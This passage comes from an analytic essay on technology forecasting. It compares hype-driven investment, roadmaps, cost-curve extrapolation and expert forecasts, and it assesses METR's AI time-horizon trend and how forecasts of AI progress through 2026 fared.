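The theory fits the chip industry, where a row of figures for 2007 became a specification that suppliers had to meet. It also fits the national computing programmes that followed Japan's Fifth Generation announcement. It has trouble explaining failures such as the chip makers' promise of 450 mm wafers, which never became a requirement for their suppliers. A supporter of the theory could reply that this expectation was not shared widely enough, but that reply is only useful if someone can tell which expectations are shared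 widely enough before seeing where the money goes.

It would count against the theory if funders paid the same for equally good results whatever the researchers had promised, or if money regularly arrived before the promises. Case studies rarely allow either check, because most follow one technology that got funded, and promises that nobody believed leave few documents behind. The event studies test one step in the process better, since they show investors paying for a promise with nothing behind it. They provide little evidence about the later steps, because share prices usually fell back before anybody could build much.

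### What the money bought

In *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019), Jeffrey Funk, a technology consultant and former professor, argues that hype sends start-up money to the wrong places. He points to the record losses of Uber, Lyft and WeWork, and to the more than $7 billion that ride-sharing companies together lost in 2018. Meanwhile, venture capital for semiconductors, fibre optics, mobile communications and medical instruments had fallen sharply since 2002–03. He blames venture capitalists, consultants, universities and technology news sites, all of which benefit from high expectations of a new technology.

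His clearest example of a forecast that attracted money is nanotechnology. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation predicted that the field would be worth $1 trillion by 2015, and partly because of that forecast the government spent more than $20 billion on it. In 2019 the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, the most hyped materials, was far below $5 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because the forecast covered the whole field, not just these materials.

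Funk is less convincing on cause. He attributes the fall in funding for chips and similar technologies to declining research productivity, meaning that each new advance needed more researchers. That would have given investors good reason to leave even without hype. Losses in 2018 were also a poor guide to which companies would fail. WeWork went bankrupt in 2023, but Tesla, which he criticised for losing money, has made an annual profit since 2020, and Uber reported its first annual operating profit in 2023. He also doubted that driverless cars would cope with every situation. They still can't, but Waymo has found a business without that ability.

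Carlota Perez, the economist O'Reilly cited on bubbles, makes the best-known argument on the other side. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) she describes five revolutions since the 1770s, each with two halves. In the first half, financiers pour money into the new technology, usually creating a bubble. After the crash, other businesses put what the financiers funded to ordinary use. In two such bubbles, investors built networks faster than cautious ones would have. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s ruined many shareholders and left behind about 6,000 miles of line. In the late 1990s telephone companies laid far more optical fibre than they could sell, and later internet companies used it cheaply.

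A study described in strategy+business gives some support to a milder version of her view. In a random sample of companies that had sought venture capital in 1999, 48% were still in business five years later. That is about the normal survival rate for new American firms, so the boom produced more workable businesses than its famous failures suggest. But the sample included companies whether or not they got the money, and their survival doesn't show that the boom left behind lasting infrastructure like railways.

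Funk and Perez can both be right, because Funk counts what investors lost and what they might have funded instead, while Perez counts what the boom left for everyone else. Whether a given boom supports Funk or Perez depends on whether the money bought something durable. Web3's boom left stablecoins and little else of wide use. Neither argument depends on labels having caused the spending. A railway bubble would fit Perez's pattern just as well if investors had overestimated the traffic.

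### Roadmaps are different from names

All of the event studies concern a single fashionable word. The closest thing to a test of a staged scheme is *Tech Frenzy Fallout* (Gao and colleagues, 2025), which used the phases of Gartner's hype cycle to classify what American companies said about emerging technologies in their filings from 2010 to 2019. Companies that disclosed a technology in its excitement or disillusionment phase were more likely to have a share price crash, while those that disclosed a mature one were less likely to. This suggests that the phases are of some use in describing risk. But the researchers applied the phases themselves, so the result does not show that investors responded to Gartner's labels.

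Gartner's charts are dated, so a researcher could check whether suppliers' share prices or start-up funding changed when Gartner moved a technology, as it did in 2024 when it put cloud AI services back in the trough. A better test would compare technologies that narrowly made the chart with those Gartner considered and left out. There seems to be no published study of either kind.

The remaining evidence comes from case histories, in which plans influenced investment more than forecasts did. The chip roadmap and the 5G licence conditions steered spending, and both had deadlines and somebody who could enforce them. The vendor-defined schemes had neither, and it is hard to name an investment that depended on one of them.

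There is good evidence that a fashionable label raises a small company's share price for days or weeks, and fair evidence that it helps companies raise money. The effect is small or absent for large companies. There is almost no evidence that the order of stages in a numbered roadmap directs investment, and the history of self-driving cars suggests otherwise, since Argo AI and Cruise skipped Level 3.

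## How trend extrapolation and expert forecasts have done

The weak record of most stage schemes counts against them only if some other method does better. Two alternatives are to extend the past trend of something measurable, such as a price, and to ask experts what they expect. Researchers have compared forecasts from both methods with what happened.

### Moore's curve and Wright's curve

Moore's forecasts for chips are one case of a general rule that a technology improves by the same percentage every year. For costs the formula is *y* = *A*e⁻ᵐᵗ, where *y* is the cost of one unit after *t* years, *A* is the initial cost and *m* sets how fast it falls. After studying what it cost to build aeroplanes, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that cost depends on experience instead. His formula is *y* = *Bx*⁻ʷ, where *x* is the total number of units manufacturers have made, *B*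 is the cost of the first one and *w* sets how quickly they learn. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2⁻ʷ.

Suppose a battery costs $100 once manufacturers have made a million, and each doubling of the total cuts the cost by 20% (so *w* is about 0.32). After three doublings, at eight million batteries, Wright's rule gives a cost of 100 × 0.8³, or about $51. If the total doubles every two years, three doublings take six years, and a Moore-type curve that falls by 10.6% a year also gives $51. The two rules disagree only if production stops doubling every two years. If a slump held the total to two million after six years, Wright's rule would give $80 and Moore's would still give $51.

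Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both rules and four variants on 62 technologies, many of them chemicals. They fitted each formula to the data up to a given past year and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed. Wright's rule did best, with Moore's close behind. The two rules agree when production grows exponentially, as it had for most of these technologies.

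Nagy and colleagues also found that errors grew predictably with the forecast horizon. They measured error as the gap between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts the same as a forecast of half. The square root of this error typically grew by 2.5 percentage points a year, so if the error starts near zero, a ten-year forecast has roughly four times the error of a five-year one. Planners can allow for errors of predictable size, but none of the stage schemes came with an estimate of how wrong it was likely to be.

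These results probably overstate the method's accuracy a little, because a technology needs years of price data to be included in the study. The magnetic bubble memories that Withington expected in fifth-generation computers were sold for only a short time, so there is little price data to fit a curve to. A curve is a good guide to the cost of a technology that stays on the market, but forecasters don't know in advance which technologies will.

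### Expert forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020, published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A forecast was entirely true if someone in any advanced country had a system that had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

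That is a high score for forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead, but the threshold was generous, since a single experimental system anywhere in the world was enough. Kott and Perconti also left out statements too vague to grade and publications that gave no clear date. They did not count technologies the forecasters had missed, which they call perhaps the more profound limitation. However, they also removed qualifiers such as "if research makes enough progress" and graded what was left as a flat prediction, which worked against the forecasters.

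Kott and Perconti's sources may also have been the ones that aged well. One of the five was a thriller, Ralph Peters's *The War in 2020*, and they remark on the "uncanny accuracy" of some of its technology. Other thrillers of the period presumably got the future wrong, and few people would look to them for forecasts.

Earlier retrospectives, which Kott and Perconti summarise, range much more widely.

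| Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military technology for 2020 | 20–30 years | A working system by 2020, anywhere | 0.76 on average |
| Technology for 2000, published in 1967 | 33 years | A reviewer's judgement | About 80% in computers and communications, under 50% elsewhere |
| Mental health care, made in 1981 | 30 years | Whether each of 18 events had happened | 13 of 18 |
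| Technology events with a stated year | 11 years or more | Arrival close to that year | 14% |

The last row comes from a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which counted a forecast as correct if it was early or late by no more than 30% of its horizon. A forecast made 20 years ahead therefore had a 12-year window, and most still missed it. Kott and Perconti scored a forecast as fully correct if the technology existed by 2020, even if it had arrived ten years early. This difference in scoring probably explains much of the gap between 0.76 and 14%, which suggests that experts are better at predicting what will be possible than when.

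Albright (2002) graded the forecasts that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* The forecasts about computing did better than those in other fields, which Albright attributed to computers already being on a steady path of rising capability and falling cost in 1967. If so, the experts did best where they had a trend to extend, even if they never plotted it. Kott and Perconti found the same split between fields. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

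### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known curve in AI tracks "time horizons", the task lengths that METR measures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

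The hours measure how long a person would take, and a model usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster. That person is new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who knew the code well would need less time. A set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still counts as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them at once.

METR has estimated the doubling time of this measure several times.

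| Published | Period covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | About 3 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | About 7 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | About 17 times |
| November 2026 | Latest trend | About 3.6 months | About 10 times |

The January figures come from METR (2026), and the November figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the change in the figures comes from changes in the tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, which made progress look faster although neither model had changed.

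The estimated growth rate is still more reliable than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the rest.

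Time horizons don't measure difficulty in even steps either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, which may have exaggerated their progress in those years but can't explain how fast they have progressed since.

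### How extrapolations of the horizon did

In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. Extending the seven-month doubling by 20 months gives about 7 hours for November 2026, but METR's best figure for a public model was 27 hours. A four-month doubling gives 32 hours, which is much closer. METR had noted in March 2025 that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, although, as *METR Time Horizons* points out, only six models supported this. Forecasters therefore knew about the faster trend but had little reason to prefer it to the seven-month one.

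Some people expected AI to progress faster than it did. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back on arguments for very fast progress that could have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours by METR's estimate at the time.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, when the long-run trend implied somewhat under 20. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. With a few weeks of the year left, METR's November figure of 27 hours is very close to the first forecast and far below the second. The comparison is rough, because the November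 figure uses new and harder tasks, and Cotra had doubted that anyone could build tasks to measure such long horizons. But the February estimate had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, so it was weak evidence for such a large revision.

*METR Time Horizons* has so far made the opposite mistake. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could no longer raise that share quickly. The argument was sensible, but in November the time horizon was still growing about tenfold a year.

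Trends can also change without warning. A language model's "log-perplexity" measures how badly it predicts each next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in January 2026 would have underestimated the pace sevenfold.

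### Scoring the people who forecast AI

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd, who had made forecasts of his own, compared 18 months of predictions about AI with what happened. He found that the public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were the furthest off, and that both expected slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given good forecasts.

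Some forecasts missed by a wide margin. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more bullish than most forecasts, but AI scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026, 28 years earlier, and admits giving it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

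AI companies see their unreleased models months before anyone else and decide how to use their computing power. These advantages favour vendors' timing, and OpenAI's dated milestones fit that. But carmakers had similar advantages in 2016, and their predicted dates were much less accurate. By Todd's rule, a two-year promise should take two to six years to come true, but Tesla's 2015 promise of complete autonomy within two years took more than ten to come even partly true.

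AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker, is less favorable. By August it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed, including Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the "loudest" claims, which are likely to be bolder than average. It also marks a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, whereas Todd would call that slightly optimistic, so the two verdicts conflict less than they seem to.

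A bigger worry is that Todd scored a single period in which progress sped up. Optimists look good in such a period whether or not they have any insight, and company leaders are usually optimists. Even in that period, *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, first put the actual pace at 65% of the scenario's in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and in July raised this to about 75%. At 75%, actual progress would fall about four months behind the scenario over 15 months.

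Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI in this way because the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They cite large surveys of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between one survey and the next, in 2023, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The definition matters more than the survey year, since the two 2023 medians are 69 years apart.

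### What a curve leaves out

A trend line forecasts only what its makers measured. METR measures well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and its own research found that AI does much worse when people judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that needs judgement, and its staff found none of the results useful.

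The gap appears inside companies too. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from the index with those OpenAI and Google observed in their own research, both at an 80% success rate. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

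Naam's ratios show that most people could underestimate progress on benchmarks while those who extended the benchmark curves overestimated progress at work. The ratios don't show that METR measured its own tasks badly, because they compare an estimate with a measurement, and the companies' everyday work is messier than any benchmark. Todd's scores mostly cover benchmarks and revenue. The cautious forecasters were right about the wider economy, where they expected no large effect on growth or jobs by now.

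The unit of measurement can also stop being useful. Cotra suspects that most year-long projects are bundles of tasks that each last a few weeks. If so, a team of agents that can each do two weeks' work might complete a much longer project, and a time horizon measured in months would mean little.

Trend curves do not show which new abilities will come with the improvement or what people will do with them. Moore's curve held for decades, but it gave no indication that smartphones or language models would follow. A forecaster in 2019 with a perfect copy of METR's curve up to 2026 would have known roughly when AI could handle a day's programming, but the curve would not have helped them guess that AI would prove research-level theorems before it could design a test that METR's staff wanted to use.
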